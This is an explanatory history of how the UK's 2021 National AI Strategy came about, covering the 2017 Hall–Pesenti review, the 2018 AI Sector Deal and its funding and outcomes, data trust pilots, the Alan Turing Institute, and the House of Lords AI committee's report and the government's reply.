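# Origins of the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy: the Hall–Pesenti Review, the AI Sector Deal, the Office for AI and the Lords Committee

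## The 2017 Hall–Pesenti review

The United Kingdom published its first National AI Strategy in September 2021. Ministers laid the groundwork over the previous four years by commissioning an outside review of the AI industry, signing a funded agreement with that industry, and setting up a small policy unit and a council of experts. A House of Lords committee with a wider remit also examined AI during part of this period. The review, by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, came first. It focused on economic growth because the government's interest in AI began with the country's productivity.

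Theresa May's government, in office from 2016 to 2019, wanted an Industrial Strategy, a long-term plan to raise the value of what workers produce per hour. The UK had near-record employment, but its workers produced less per hour than those in Germany, France, the United States or Italy. The government's *Industrial Strategy* white paper of November 2017 attributed much of this gap to a "long tail" of weak firms behind some excellent ones. It also named four "Grand Challenges", large changes that ministers hoped would benefit British industry. AI and data came first on the list, followed by clean growth, the future of mobility and an ageing society.

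Ten months earlier, in the green paper (a consultation document) that preceded the white paper, ministers had offered to negotiate a "sector deal" with any sector that brought the government a plan to transform itself. Two ministries had a stake in a deal for AI. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), under Greg Clark, ran the Industrial Strategy, while the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), under Karen Bradley, was responsible for digital policy. The UK government's *Executive summary* of the Digital Strategy repeated the offer to digital firms and included one sentence on a review of how the AI industry could "thrive and grow". Hancock (2017), then the minister for digital, announced the strategy to Parliament on 1 March 2017.

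The UK government's press release *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector* had named the reviewers three days before. Hall was Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton and a former president of both the British Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery. She was the latter's first president from outside North America. Pesenti ran BenevolentTech, the technology arm of BenevolentAI, a British company that used AI to speed up scientific discovery. He had previously co-founded Vivisimo, a search company that IBM bought, and led the development of IBM's Watson platform. By April 2018, when he and Hall put their names to the UK government's deal with the industry, he was vice president of AI at Facebook.

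For an independent review of this kind, ministers pick outsiders, set them a question and publish the answer, but they do not have to act on it. This review was independent of ministers but not of the industry. One of the two reviewers ran part of an AI company, and the government headed its announcement *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). Clark thanked "the industry" for the review and described it as the industry's vision, in a statement that appears in full in the University of Southampton's *Southampton Professor calls for UK to make the most of its AI* (2017).

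Hall and Pesenti had a little over seven months for the review, which they published on 15 October 2017 after consulting more than 100 experts. They left out ethics, robotics and the effects of AI on jobs to keep the work manageable. Robotics already had its own reviews, and the Lords committee was taking evidence on ethics. Leaving out jobs had a drawback, explained below in the discussion of the forecast they relied on.

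### The argument and its numbers

Hall and Pesenti (2017), in *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, began with the reasons AI had improved so fast. Modern systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so they need a great deal of data. They also need powerful computers and people with rare skills. A country that wants an AI industry has to supply all three. The UK was among the leaders "for the present at least", but its organisations had no easy way to share their data, its universities trained too few specialists, and its companies, universities and public bodies coordinated badly. Other countries were investing heavily, and Hall and Pesenti warned that the UK would lose its lead if nobody acted.

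Hall gave some of the evidence for the UK's claimed lead in an article for the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises government on infrastructure. Google had bought the London company DeepMind but kept its headquarters in King's Cross, and founders had started a new British AI company almost every week for three years. But only one in ten UK AI firms had reached the late "growth" stage of funding, compared with one in five in the United States. This suggests a shortage of investment in maturing companies, and oddly, none of the review's recommendations deals with it directly.

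The review made headlines with the estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the UK economy by 2035. Hall and Pesenti took the figure from the consulting firm Accenture. For each of 12 countries, Purdy and Daugherty's Accenture paper, *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, compares a 2035 baseline without the effect of AI with a 2035 in which the economy has fully absorbed it. The paper puts the UK's annual output in 2035 at $3,206 billion in the baseline and $4,020 billion with AI, a difference of $814 billion. Annual growth rises from 2.5% to 3.9%, according to Business Wire's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth*, the release that announced the research.

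Nearly all of that gain depends on one modelling choice. Economists usually explain growth by more capital, more labour, or better use of both, which they call total factor productivity. Electricity, railways and computers all enter the sums through the third route. Purdy and Daugherty added AI as a new factor of production, a hybrid of capital and labour that can do work by itself and improves as it learns. Of the UK's $814 billion, $416 billion comes from "intelligent automation" and $319 billion from AI that helps existing workers and machines do more. Only $78 billion comes through ordinary productivity. So if AI turns out to behave like earlier technologies, the British gain shrinks to less than a tenth of the headline. (For the United States they published the modest version too: $897 billion, against $8.3 trillion.)

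The largest part of the forecast gain, then, comes from machines doing work that people would otherwise do. Hall and Pesenti counted that gain but set aside its possible effect on employment. Purdy and Daugherty attribute the results mainly to how well a country spreads new technology through its economy. The forecast therefore supports Hall and Pesenti's aim of getting British firms to use AI, wherever it comes from, better than their aim of hosting the companies that build it.

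Officials did not treat the $814 billion figure as firm either. In February 2017 they had converted it into £654 billion. In the November white paper they replaced it with another estimate, £232 billion by 2030, which is for an earlier year but is barely more than a third of the size. More recently, BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity* estimates that AI will add between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity, whereas Accenture estimated that it would add 1.4 points to annual growth. The measures differ somewhat, and BCG assumed no improvement in AI beyond current capabilities, so the gap does not prove Accenture wrong. A 2026 Accenture report, summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Harnessing frontier AI capabilities to unlock frontline productivity and growth* (2026), says that the UK has yet to gain most of the benefit, and attributes this more to organisations than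 to technology.

Hall and Pesenti also projected how many people with AI skills the country would need. They called that projection "crude" themselves.

### Eighteen recommendations

The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) sets out three proposals on data, six on skills, three on research and six on the uptake of AI across the economy and the public sector.

The first of the three data proposals is for data trusts, described below. The other two concern research. One would have publicly funded projects publish their underlying data in machine-readable form, with clear terms of use. The other would by default let anyone with the right to read a published paper run software over it, a practice known as text and data mining, so long as the product does not replace the original.

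The review's main numerical targets were for skills. It recommended that industry fund a new Master's programme in AI with a first intake of 300 students, and that government and universities create at least 200 extra PhD places, with more each year as the country gained academics to supervise them. These figures look more like starting points for negotiation than the result of a calculation, because the projection of demand was so rough. Hall and Pesenti also wanted universities to find out whether graduates in other subjects would take a one-year conversion degree, and to offer online courses that count towards a Master's. They proposed a fellowship scheme, the Turing AI Fellowships, to recruit researchers from abroad. They also asked for a more diverse workforce, partly for a technical reason. Hall wrote in her article that a narrow group of designers may build its own biases into the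 data and the systems.

For research, the Hall–Pesenti review recommended that the Alan Turing Institute, then limited to five universities, become the national institute for AI and data science. It also recommended that universities adopt clearer and, where possible, common terms for licensing inventions and forming spin-out companies. Its third proposal, on computing power, is thin given that the review had named this as one of AI's three necessities. It asked the Turing Institute, two research councils and the universities' technology body to pool their demand and negotiate together, but did not ask for a new machine.

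The recommendations on uptake include the AI Council, a programme to prepare the public sector for AI, and more support for AI businesses from the Department for International Trade. Under these recommendations, the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the Turing Institute would write a framework for explaining decisions that AI systems make. The trade association techUK would produce practical guidance for companies, and existing innovation funds would set challenges that use public data.

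Five of the 18 recommendations are addressed not to ministers but to universities, companies or techUK, which an independent review has little power to direct. The review did not recommend an Office for AI, the joint DCMS–BEIS unit that became the centre of AI policy in Whitehall. That idea came from the government's response.

### Data trusts

The data trust was the review's most original proposal and the one that readers found hardest to define. A start-up might want to predict delays on a bus network using an operator's years of records. Without a trust, the two have to negotiate from scratch which records the start-up may use and for what purpose, how to keep them secure, and who gains from the result. Their agreement doesn't help the next pair, who have to start again.

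Hall and Pesenti wanted to make such agreements repeatable. They used "data trust" to mean a set of relationships between those who hold data and those who want to use it, not a company or other legal entity. These relationships would follow a standard framework that already takes account of the parties' legal duties. A new Data Trusts Support Organisation would write the templates, tools and guidance, and would by default act as trustee, the third party that helps the others manage the arrangement.

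Small firms stood to gain most if templates lowered the cost of data-sharing agreements. A large technology company has data from its own users and can pay lawyers to negotiate for more, whereas a start-up usually has neither advantage, and the cost of a bespoke agreement may be enough to end its project.

Hall suggested that public money should support the new organisation at first, that the Royal Society or the Open Data Institute could host it, and that trusts should grow one sector at a time. Transport was a good place to begin, since open data on London's network had already led to apps such as Citymapper. Health offered greater potential benefits but was more difficult. Silicon UK's report on the review cited the Information Commissioner's ruling that an arrangement giving DeepMind NHS patient data had broken privacy rules. Trusts were meant to prevent such breaches as well as speed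 up the paperwork.

Within four days, Sue McLean, a technology lawyer at Baker McKenzie, had published a list of doubts in SCL's *AI Report* (2017). She asked what a data trust was, if not a contract between two parties. The term did not fit the long-established meaning of "trust" and "trustee" in English law. She could not see what the support organisation would do once the parties had signed, or why it should advise on data protection law when the regulator already did so. She also did not think one template could serve both drug companies sharing personal data and oil companies sharing sensor readings.

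Hall's plan to work sector by sector partly answers the last objection, because a template for transport need not suit a drug company. The question about the trustee is harder to answer. If the contract governs everything, the trustee has only the powers the contract gives it, and the review left those to be worked out. Hall may have added to the confusion by calling data trusts "legal frameworks" in her own summary. The government later funded pilots, which first had to define the term.

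### The AI Council

Hall and Pesenti proposed the AI Council to remedy poor coordination. It would bring together industry, universities and the public sector, have a champion at Cabinet level, and make sure the other recommendations were carried out. They intended the council to do much of the job that ministers later gave to civil servants in the Office for AI, but the council that eventually met was an advisory committee.

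Hall and Pesenti did not want their proposed AI Council to oversee ethics. Its members could discuss fairness, transparency and accountability, but a body meant to expand an industry has a conflict of interest in judging that industry's conduct. The government later gave the job of advising on ethics to a separate body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

McLean worried instead that a single council could not suit every application of AI. She expected regulators and companies to keep working out the rules within each sector, as insurers were already doing for driverless cars.

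### First responses

McLean welcomed the proposals on skills and thought businesses would be relieved that the review recommended no new regulation. Her wider complaint was that the review, written by technologists for an industry, barely covered liability, privacy or how to divide risk between the maker and the user of a system, and had little on cooperation with other countries. She also pointed out that the proposed framework for explaining AI decisions would not cover systems that use no personal data, because they fall outside the Information Commissioner's remit.

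The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, was warmer. Its *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) listed the points on which the review matched the Society's earlier report on machine learning, including funded Master's courses, more PhD training and open data. The agreement is not very surprising, since the Society had fed that report into the review and Hall was naming the Society as a possible home for the data trusts organisation. Ottoline Leyser, who had co-chaired a study of data governance for the Society and the British Academy, used the occasion to call for a system to manage the risks of data use to individuals and communities, which Hall and Pesenti had left to others.

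At first, ministers promised only to consider the recommendations in talks towards a possible sector deal. On 27 November 2017, six weeks after the review came out, Clark launched the Industrial Strategy white paper. The UK government's *Government unveils Industrial Strategy to boost productivity and earning power* (2017) lists AI among the first four sectors to get a deal, alongside construction, life sciences and the car industry. The white paper describes the AI deal as a response to Hall and Pesenti.

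## The 2018 AI Sector Deal

Greg Clark and Matt Hancock launched the AI Sector Deal at Imperial College London on 26 April 2018, six months after the Hall–Pesenti review came out. A Sector Deal was a published agreement under the Industrial Strategy in which the government and one industry each listed what they would do to make that industry more productive. Research Professional News counted ten such deals by spring 2019.

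The deal was a list of separate programmes, some of which still needed the Treasury to approve a business case. Johns described a fund in *UK launches £1bn AI fund at Imperial College London*, but there was no single pot of money. The deal was not a law, so a company that never opened its promised London office would break no rule. It was also not a strategy, and ministers gave the job of creating one to the new Office for AI, working with the new AI Council.

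Clark, Hancock (by then the cabinet minister in charge of DCMS), Hall and Pesenti signed the deal. More than 50 companies and organisations had contributed, but no company or trade association signed for the industry. It was a little odd that Hall and Pesenti were endorsing the government's response to their own review.

### Where the £0.95 billion came from

The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* gives the total as "up to £0.95 billion". This consists of up to £603 million in newly allocated funding from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million from existing budgets. The deal lists £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles alongside these sums.

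Press accounts differed on the vehicle money. National Technology News' *UK seals £1bn AI deal* counted most of it within the £342 million. Feldman (2018), in *UK Commits a Billion Pounds to AI Development*, added £603 million and £342 million to get £945 million, excluding the vehicle money. The wording of the deal supports Feldman. The deal also lists £300 million for data science and AI research and £42 million for the Alan Turing Institute, both from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, which total exactly £342 million. The deal does not say that these two items make up the figure, but if they do, it includes no vehicle money.

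The vehicle money had already appeared in the car industry's own deal of 10 January 2018, which the UK government's *Government agrees landmark Sector Deal to establish UK as world leader* announced. By then officials had committed £151 million of the £250 million to particular projects.

The UK government's launch announcement, *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), lists almost £300 million in new private investment and more than £300 million in new government funding. New public money therefore made up only about a third of the headline total, and the rest came from companies and existing budgets.

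Some of the private money was also rather uncertain. The Canadian venture capital firm Chrysalix expected to invest 40% to 60% of a $250 million fund through a new European headquarters in the UK. Ministers presented this as "up to £110 million", roughly the top of the range, although the investments would not necessarily be made in the UK. Their list of new investments also included a £10 million supercomputer at Cambridge, which the university and two research councils had paid for.

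Alongside these sums, the deal included much that ministers had already announced. The previous November, they had announced £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance, £20 million for technology in public services and £84 million for computing teachers. The deal even mentions Amazon's 24,000 UK staff, only about 5,000 of whom worked in corporate or research jobs in London.

### What the reviewers asked for and what ministers promised

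| | Review, October 2017 | Deal, April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Master's places | Industry-funded, first intake of 300 | Industry-funded, 200 students a year |
| PhD places | At least 200 extra, growing each year | 200 extra a year by 2020–21; at least 1,000 supported at any one time by 2025 |
| Turing Fellowships | An international scheme with a fund for recruiting talent | A first group of 10, open to people already in the UK |
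| Data trusts | A programme to develop them | Work with industry to "explore" them |
| Alan Turing Institute | Make it the national institute for AI and data science | Support its plans to expand into that role |
| Right to mine published research | Establish it by default | No commitment |

PhDs were the only area where ministers clearly offered more than Hall and Pesenti had requested. They cut the proposed Master's intake by a third, and expanded the aim of a fellowship meant mainly to attract people so that it would also help retain them.

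The Sector Deal omitted the proposed right to mine published research. Its closest commitment was to "legal certainty" over sharing data under the Data Protection Bill, which dealt with personal data rather than the rights in journal articles. Ministers also dropped the request that publicly funded researchers publish their data, and instead made a looser promise to release more public data in formats suitable for machine learning.

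### Doctoral training

The doctoral programme is the deal's clearest success, although ministers described its target in several ways. The deal promised at least 1,000 government-supported places at any one time, while the press release of the same day promised 1,000 PhDs by 2025. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019), an account of the deal's first year, gave the target as "1,000 new PhDs over the next 5 years" at 16 new training centres.

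Keeping 1,000 students in training at once takes more recruitment than enrolling 1,000 over five years. If a PhD takes four years, the first requires about 250 new students a year, while the second requires 200 and keeps about 800 in training at once. The centres alone could not have met the original promise, but the government may have met it because research councils also fund AI students elsewhere.

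Times Higher Education reported that the funding came to £100 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, £78 million from industry and £23 million from universities. Ministers had expected about £60 million from industry. The scheme continued after the government that began it had left office. Donelan (2024), then science secretary, told a Lords committee that a further £117 million had gone into 12 more centres in October 2023, and that the two rounds together would support up to 1,900 students. With another five centres on the way, the newer ones would take in at least 230 students a year.

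Public funding for the Turing AI Fellowships grew from £46 million in 2021 to £66 million by 2024. In autumn 2026 UKRI funded 20 more fellows, including two at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *New Turing AI Fellows will help strengthen the UK's AI capability* (2026).

### Master's courses

The industry-funded Master's went much less well, though this is hard to tell from the official record. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists 18 organisations that had sponsored places or work placements but does not give the number of students.

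*Evaluation of the Industrial Masters in AI (IMAI) programme* (Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues at the research firm Ecorys, 2022) draws on the programme's records and interviews with 23 people. It found that 19 companies had provided 125 scholarships and placements over three years, whereas the target in the business case was 200 in the first year alone. Companies had contributed about £1.3 million, against a hoped-for £5 million.

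Even the figure of 125 overstates the result, because it includes work placements as well as funded degrees. In the first two years companies paid for just 46 scholarships, some combined with a placement. One company supplied 20 of the first year's 55 offers by continuing an existing arrangement with a university, and only its current employees could apply for those 20. No university in the north of England took part.

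The evaluation had limited evidence. A survey of 442 companies drew 12 replies, the records had gaps, and nobody had collected data on what happened to the students. The pandemic also made employers cautious, but the scheme's main problem seems to have been its design. The government spent only £394,000, which went to the Institute of Coding to introduce companies to universities, and never wrote the target of 200 into the grant agreement. Several companies told the evaluators that they saw little reason to sponsor a student who might then work for somebody else.

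The Institute of Coding thought the programme had still given a good return. The evaluators divided the companies' spending by the government's to get a ratio of 3.3, which is generous because it counts money that at least one company would have spent anyway.

Conversion courses, which turn graduates in other subjects into AI or data specialists, grew much faster. Hall and Pesenti had only wanted universities to find out whether anyone would take them, and the deal promised little more. In 2019 the government decided to spend £3.5 million on developing courses and £10 million on 1,000 scholarships, aimed mainly at women, Black students and disabled students.

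Mellors-Bourne (2024) evaluated this programme for the Office for Students, England's university regulator, using student records, repeated interviews with the universities and three surveys. The 28 universities involved enrolled more than 7,600 students, against a target of 2,500 additional graduates. Women, disabled students and Black students from the UK were better represented than on comparable courses.

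The aim was to add skilled workers to the UK workforce, but the share of students who lived in the UK before the course fell from 56% of the 2020–21 intake to 14% two years later. The evidence on jobs comes from 265 graduates who answered a survey about two months after finishing. Of these, 45% had a new job and 8% had started a doctorate. Many of the international students were finding work in the UK, which is promising. However, about one in ten eligible graduates replied, and those who had found work or started a doctorate may have been more likely to do so.

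Companies were reluctant to pay here as well. They co-funded just 26 scholarships, according to the Office for Students' *Postgraduate conversion courses in data science and artificial intelligence* (2022), though they also gave help in kind, such as placements and mentoring, worth £6.3 million. A later evaluation for the Office for Students found that most universities expected to offer very few scholarships once government funding ended in 2024–25. Companies seem to have been willing to give their time and to add to a large public investment in research training, but not to fund most of a Master's programme themselves.

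### The data trust pilots

The government changed the meaning of "data trust" when it began work on the idea. Hall and Pesenti had described a repeatable framework of agreements, expressly not a legal entity. The deal referred to "mechanisms" that give each party defined rights and responsibilities. By 2019 officials were calling a data trust "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". This definition partly answers the lawyer Sue McLean's question about what the trustee was for, because it implies a trustee who looks after the data on behalf of everyone involved and is independent of them. It also made a trust a bigger undertaking than the set of templates that was supposed to help small firms.

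The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes data sharing, ran three pilots with the government and its innovation agency, Innovate UK, to test whether a data trust could increase access to data without losing people's confidence in how others would use it. The pilots covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich.

The institute published its findings in April 2019. It reported "huge demand" from public, private and charitable organisations, and thought that trusts could lower the cost of sharing data, balance the interests of those involved and spread the benefits more widely. The pilots covered only the scoping and joint design of a trust, so they could show that people wanted one and could agree on its design, but not whether a working trust would be cheaper than an ordinary contract. Nor could they show whether a trust would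 fulfil the purpose of the original proposal, which was to let a second pair of organisations reuse what the first had built.

In 2019 ministers looked forward to "seeing the work on data trusts being taken forward", but did not say who would do it. Their 2021 account lists the same three pilots and no successor. Neither account mentions the support organisation that Hall and Pesenti had wanted. The related proposal for a framework to explain AI decisions led to guidance, which the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published together.

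### The Alan Turing Institute

The promise to make the Alan Turing Institute the national institute for AI was the easiest to keep, at least in name, because it already had that title in the deal. Eight universities had recently agreed to join the original five, and Lloyd's Register, Intel and Arm had contributed £30 million on top of EPSRC's £42 million.

The Alan Turing Institute found it harder to fulfil the role of a national institute than to gain the title. A panel that reviewed it for EPSRC (2024) saw clear value in having a national institute. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* reported that the panel also concluded that the Turing's governance, which still reflected the founding universities' position as its main funders, was one of the barriers to its fulfilling that role. The institute nevertheless received £100 million of core funding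 that year.

In 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, directed the Alan Turing Institute to concentrate on defence. By September its chief executive, Jean Innes, had resigned and staff were calling for a complete change of leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Another review followed in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* acknowledges the institute's scientific excellence but describes its strategic alignment and value for money as "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted the institute to have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. In response, UKRI promised to help the institute develop a plan by September.

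The new chief executive, George Williamson, has since argued that the UK needs AI of its own that no foreign supplier can cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). At the end of November, a further review found the institute on the right trajectory (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*). The institute may well recover, but with a narrower purpose than Hall and Pesenti intended. They wanted a centre for AI research that covered the whole country and all uses of AI.

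### How much credit the deal deserves

Critics of the deal can point to two weaknesses that reinforce each other: ministers made it look bigger by including old money, then reported on their own success. The Office for AI had to carry out the deal, agree the measures of success and review progress against them. Its 2019 and 2021 accounts of progress mostly list what was announced, funded or launched, with little on results. The 2021 account also includes a £210 million computing centre, run with IBM, that was not among the 2018 commitments.

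Outside scrutiny of Sector Deals was thin. The Commons BEIS Committee published an inquiry into them in March 2019, but its *Government's Industrial Strategy must not shut door to ‘neglected’ industries* (2019) shows that it studied offshore wind, steel, construction, retail and hospitality, not AI. Even industries that got a deal had found the negotiations "difficult and opaque", edie reported. The committee wanted an independent council to set measures of success and check progress regularly.

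The government set up an Industrial Strategy Council, but its *Sector Deals* describes measures that track broad economic outcomes in each sector. If AI companies became more productive after 2018, these measures could not separate the deal's effect from that of better algorithms or American investment. No independent evaluation of the AI deal as a whole appears to exist.

The strongest defence of the deal is that its summary openly separates new funding from existing budgets. Gathering scattered programmes into one document also made a single office responsible for following them up and gave outsiders a list to check. Some of the new money paid for things that lasted. Donelan put public investment in AI skills, starting with the deal's commitments, at £313 million by 2024, more than two thirds of it for doctoral centres.

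That defence is fair for the PhDs and the fellowships, which the government funded and later governments kept funding. It is much weaker for the Master's programme and the data trusts, which depended on companies or on a successor body that nobody created. The £0.95 billion total is a poor guide to how either group of programmes turned out.

The government formally withdrew the deal after publishing a new Industrial Strategy in June 2025. The withdrawal notice on the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) refers readers to the new strategy.

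## The House of Lords committee on AI

On 16 April 2018, ten days before ministers launched the Sector Deal, a committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected second chamber, published a report on AI. The report was much broader than Hall and Pesenti's review and covered ethics and jobs, both of which they had left out.

Either House of Parliament can appoint a select committee of its members to investigate a subject. Ministers do not choose the members or the subject, as they did for the Hall–Pesenti review, and the committee can question them in public. The government normally has two months to reply to a committee's report, but it does not have to follow the recommendations.

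The House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to examine the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and lawyer, chaired the 13-member committee. It received about 225 written submissions and held 22 sessions with witnesses, according to Hansard (2018), the official record of parliamentary debates. Hall, Pesenti and Hancock gave evidence. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), contains 74 recommendations.

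### Leading through ethics

The committee agreed with Hall and Pesenti that the UK was strong in AI, but it thought vague talk of "leading" was "unrealistic and unhelpful" when the United States and China were investing so much more. Other countries had chosen narrower aims. Canada wanted to attract researchers back from the United States, and Germany was concentrating on AI for manufacturing. Pesenti told the committee that the UK was too small to be the best at everything.

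The committee thought the UK should specialise in the ethical development of AI. The country had strong computer science and humanities departments, leading law firms, financial technology companies that could try ideas out, and long experience of diplomacy. The committee did not expect the United States or China to take on this role, because a few powerful companies dominated AI in the United States and the Chinese state showed little wish to limit its own use of the technology.

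The argument for ethical AI was also commercial. In UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), the announcement of the report, Clement-Jones argued that the public would trust AI, and see its benefits, if companies developed it ethically. The committee had heard that some organisations would not share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable, particularly after DeepMind's deal for NHS patient data. That is a good reason to have clear rules, but the committee had less evidence that a country could win business through a reputation for ethics. The venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge thought that companies with ethics boards would attract more customers, but the online grocer Ocado told the committee that China's lighter regulation was helping firms there to experiment faster.

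### Five principles and a code

The committee proposed five principles, an idea that Clement-Jones later credited to one of its members, the Bishop of Oxford:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data, whether as individuals, families or communities.
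4. Every citizen should have a right to education that prepares them to thrive alongside AI, in their mental and emotional lives as well as at work.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

These principles are general enough that few companies would object to them, and several, including IBM and Sage, already had their own. The committee worried that such lists would become a box-ticking exercise. When it asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how his company ensured that staff followed its principles, he struggled to answer. The government had published a draft ethical framework for its own data scientists in May 2016 but had made little progress on it since.

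The committee wanted its principles to be the starting point for a shared "AI code". The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would write the code with help from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute. The code would include checklists and worked examples for the people designing and using AI systems. Companies and public bodies would sign up voluntarily. An outside body, perhaps the Centre, would check on them and could withdraw its seal of approval in extreme cases. Parliament might later use the code as the basis for a law.

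The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch told the committee that voluntary measures could not work, because people did not agree on what was acceptable. A shared code would have partly settled that disagreement, but a company that disliked the code could refuse to sign it.

The fifth principle appears to rule out weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but the committee did not call for a ban. It asked the government to change its definition of an autonomous military system, which covered only systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Other countries' definitions included much less capable systems, and the committee thought this difference kept Britain from playing a useful part in international talks.

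### Why the committee rejected an AI law

Witnesses held three views on regulation. Many, including techUK and the Law Society, thought existing law was enough. TechUK based its argument on data protection law, and a group of academics pointed out that most AI is part of products that the law already covers.

Others wanted the government to act at once. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics argued that nobody could yet guarantee unbiased algorithms. The law firm Bristows thought that strict rules could help an industry by increasing public trust in it, as they had in aviation.

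Others were more cautious and wanted to regulate in stages, if at all. Baker McKenzie, Sue McLean's firm, suggested starting with ethical principles and planning any intervention carefully, so the government would not have to rush out rules after something went wrong.

The committee largely agreed with the more cautious witnesses. It concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". Few witnesses had said clearly what a new law should contain, and the committee was persuaded that no single set of rules could suit every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, warned that companies might stop calling their products AI to escape the rules. The committee therefore wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors. The Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would look for gaps in the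 law, and the National Audit Office would advise on whether the regulators had enough money for the extra work.

Regulating AI sector by sector made sense while most AI systems did one job in one industry. It suits general-purpose models less well, because a developer can sell the same model to banks, hospitals and schools without belonging to any of those sectors. Clement-Jones himself later made much the same objection.

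The committee also feared that countries might neglect safety and ethics in an AI "arms race". It asked the government to host a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would agree a common framework for ethical AI. The UK first hosted a global AI summit in November 2023, at Bletchley Park, and it was mainly about the safety of the most advanced models.

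### Superintelligence and "mundane" risks

The committee discussed superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass human intelligence, but regarded it as a distraction. It believed the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing", such as biased data, decisions nobody could explain, and lost jobs.

The committee made that judgement in 2018, and its chairman has since abandoned it. Clement-Jones (2026) described himself as "increasingly alarmed" in *Superintelligent AI*, a Lords debate that January, and supported a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on how to do it safely and the public backs it. The mundane risks remain, though. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately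 affect ethnic minorities. The Lords committee was right to take such harms seriously, but it dismissed superintelligence too quickly.

### Too many bodies

In November 2017, while the committee was still taking evidence, ministers announced the AI Council, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and gave the Alan Turing Institute its national role. Even before the announcement, one witness, Nicola Perrin, had complained of "a proliferation of different bodies". The committee welcomed the government's speed but agreed with her. It thought the public and the industry would not know whom to ask for advice, or where to complain about an AI system if the problem was not about data.

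The Centre had an especially wide remit. Hancock wanted it to develop an ethical framework, promote the technology's benefits, recommend policy changes, encourage standards and develop data trusts, though he warned the committee that giving it too much to do at the start would mean trying to "boil the ocean". He insisted that the Centre would not be a regulator, but his example of the approach was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment, and the government planned to give the Centre a basis in law. The committee warned ministers not to create a regulator by accident.

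The committee also warned that the Alan Turing Institute's new role must not be "simply a matter of rebranding". Pesenti had told the committee that he and Hall recommended the institute because of Turing's name, and that some people in industry doubted its effectiveness. The committee asked ministers to check the institute's funding and its reliance on seconded staff. These concerns were reasonable, given the institute's later troubles.

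The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted the Office for AI, rather than yet another new body, to write a national policy framework that matched the Industrial Strategy and included long-term commitments. The AI Council would oversee the framework, and the government would make clear which Cabinet minister was responsible for it. The Office for AI would coordinate the other bodies, which would agree their work programmes with one another every quarter. The committee also wanted annual progress reports to Parliament, because it thought unclear objectives and too little evaluation had held back earlier British AI policy.

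The plan for the Office for AI to serve as the AI Council's secretariat looks weak, because the council would have depended on the civil servants whose work it was overseeing. A Cabinet minister with clear responsibility would have mattered more.

### The government's reply of June 2018

The government replied on 28 June 2018. Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) called the reply "broadly supportive", which fairly describes its tone.

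On the committee's main proposals, the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) offers much less:

| The committee's proposal | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| No AI-specific law for now; existing regulators to lead | Agreed, with a ministerial working group and a £10 million fund for regulators |
| National Audit Office to advise on regulators' resources | No answer on the audit office |
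| National policy framework with a clear Cabinet owner | No commitment to a framework and no minister named |
| Annual reports to Parliament | No commitment; the Industrial Strategy's reporting arrangements would apply |
| Global summit in London by the end of 2019 | No answer on a summit; a list of existing policies |
| Shared AI code | Left to the Centre's future work programme |
| New definition of autonomous weapons | Refused |

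Ministers answered the policy framework and five related recommendations together, in three paragraphs almost entirely about the Alan Turing Institute. They said they had left out or only partly answered the recommendations on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation because they were still setting it up. That is a fair reason for delaying the code, but it does not explain why they said nothing about a summit or a responsible minister.

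When the Lords debated the report in November 2018, Clement-Jones called the government's reply "a mixed scorecard" and the Sector Deal "only a start" towards a national framework. Lord Stevenson, for Labour, said he could not tell from the reply where all the new bodies sat. Lord Henley, the BEIS minister, thought the government had earned "five or six out of 10", or perhaps a little more. He arranged his speech around the Hall–Pesenti review's headings instead of the committee's.

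### No Room for Complacency

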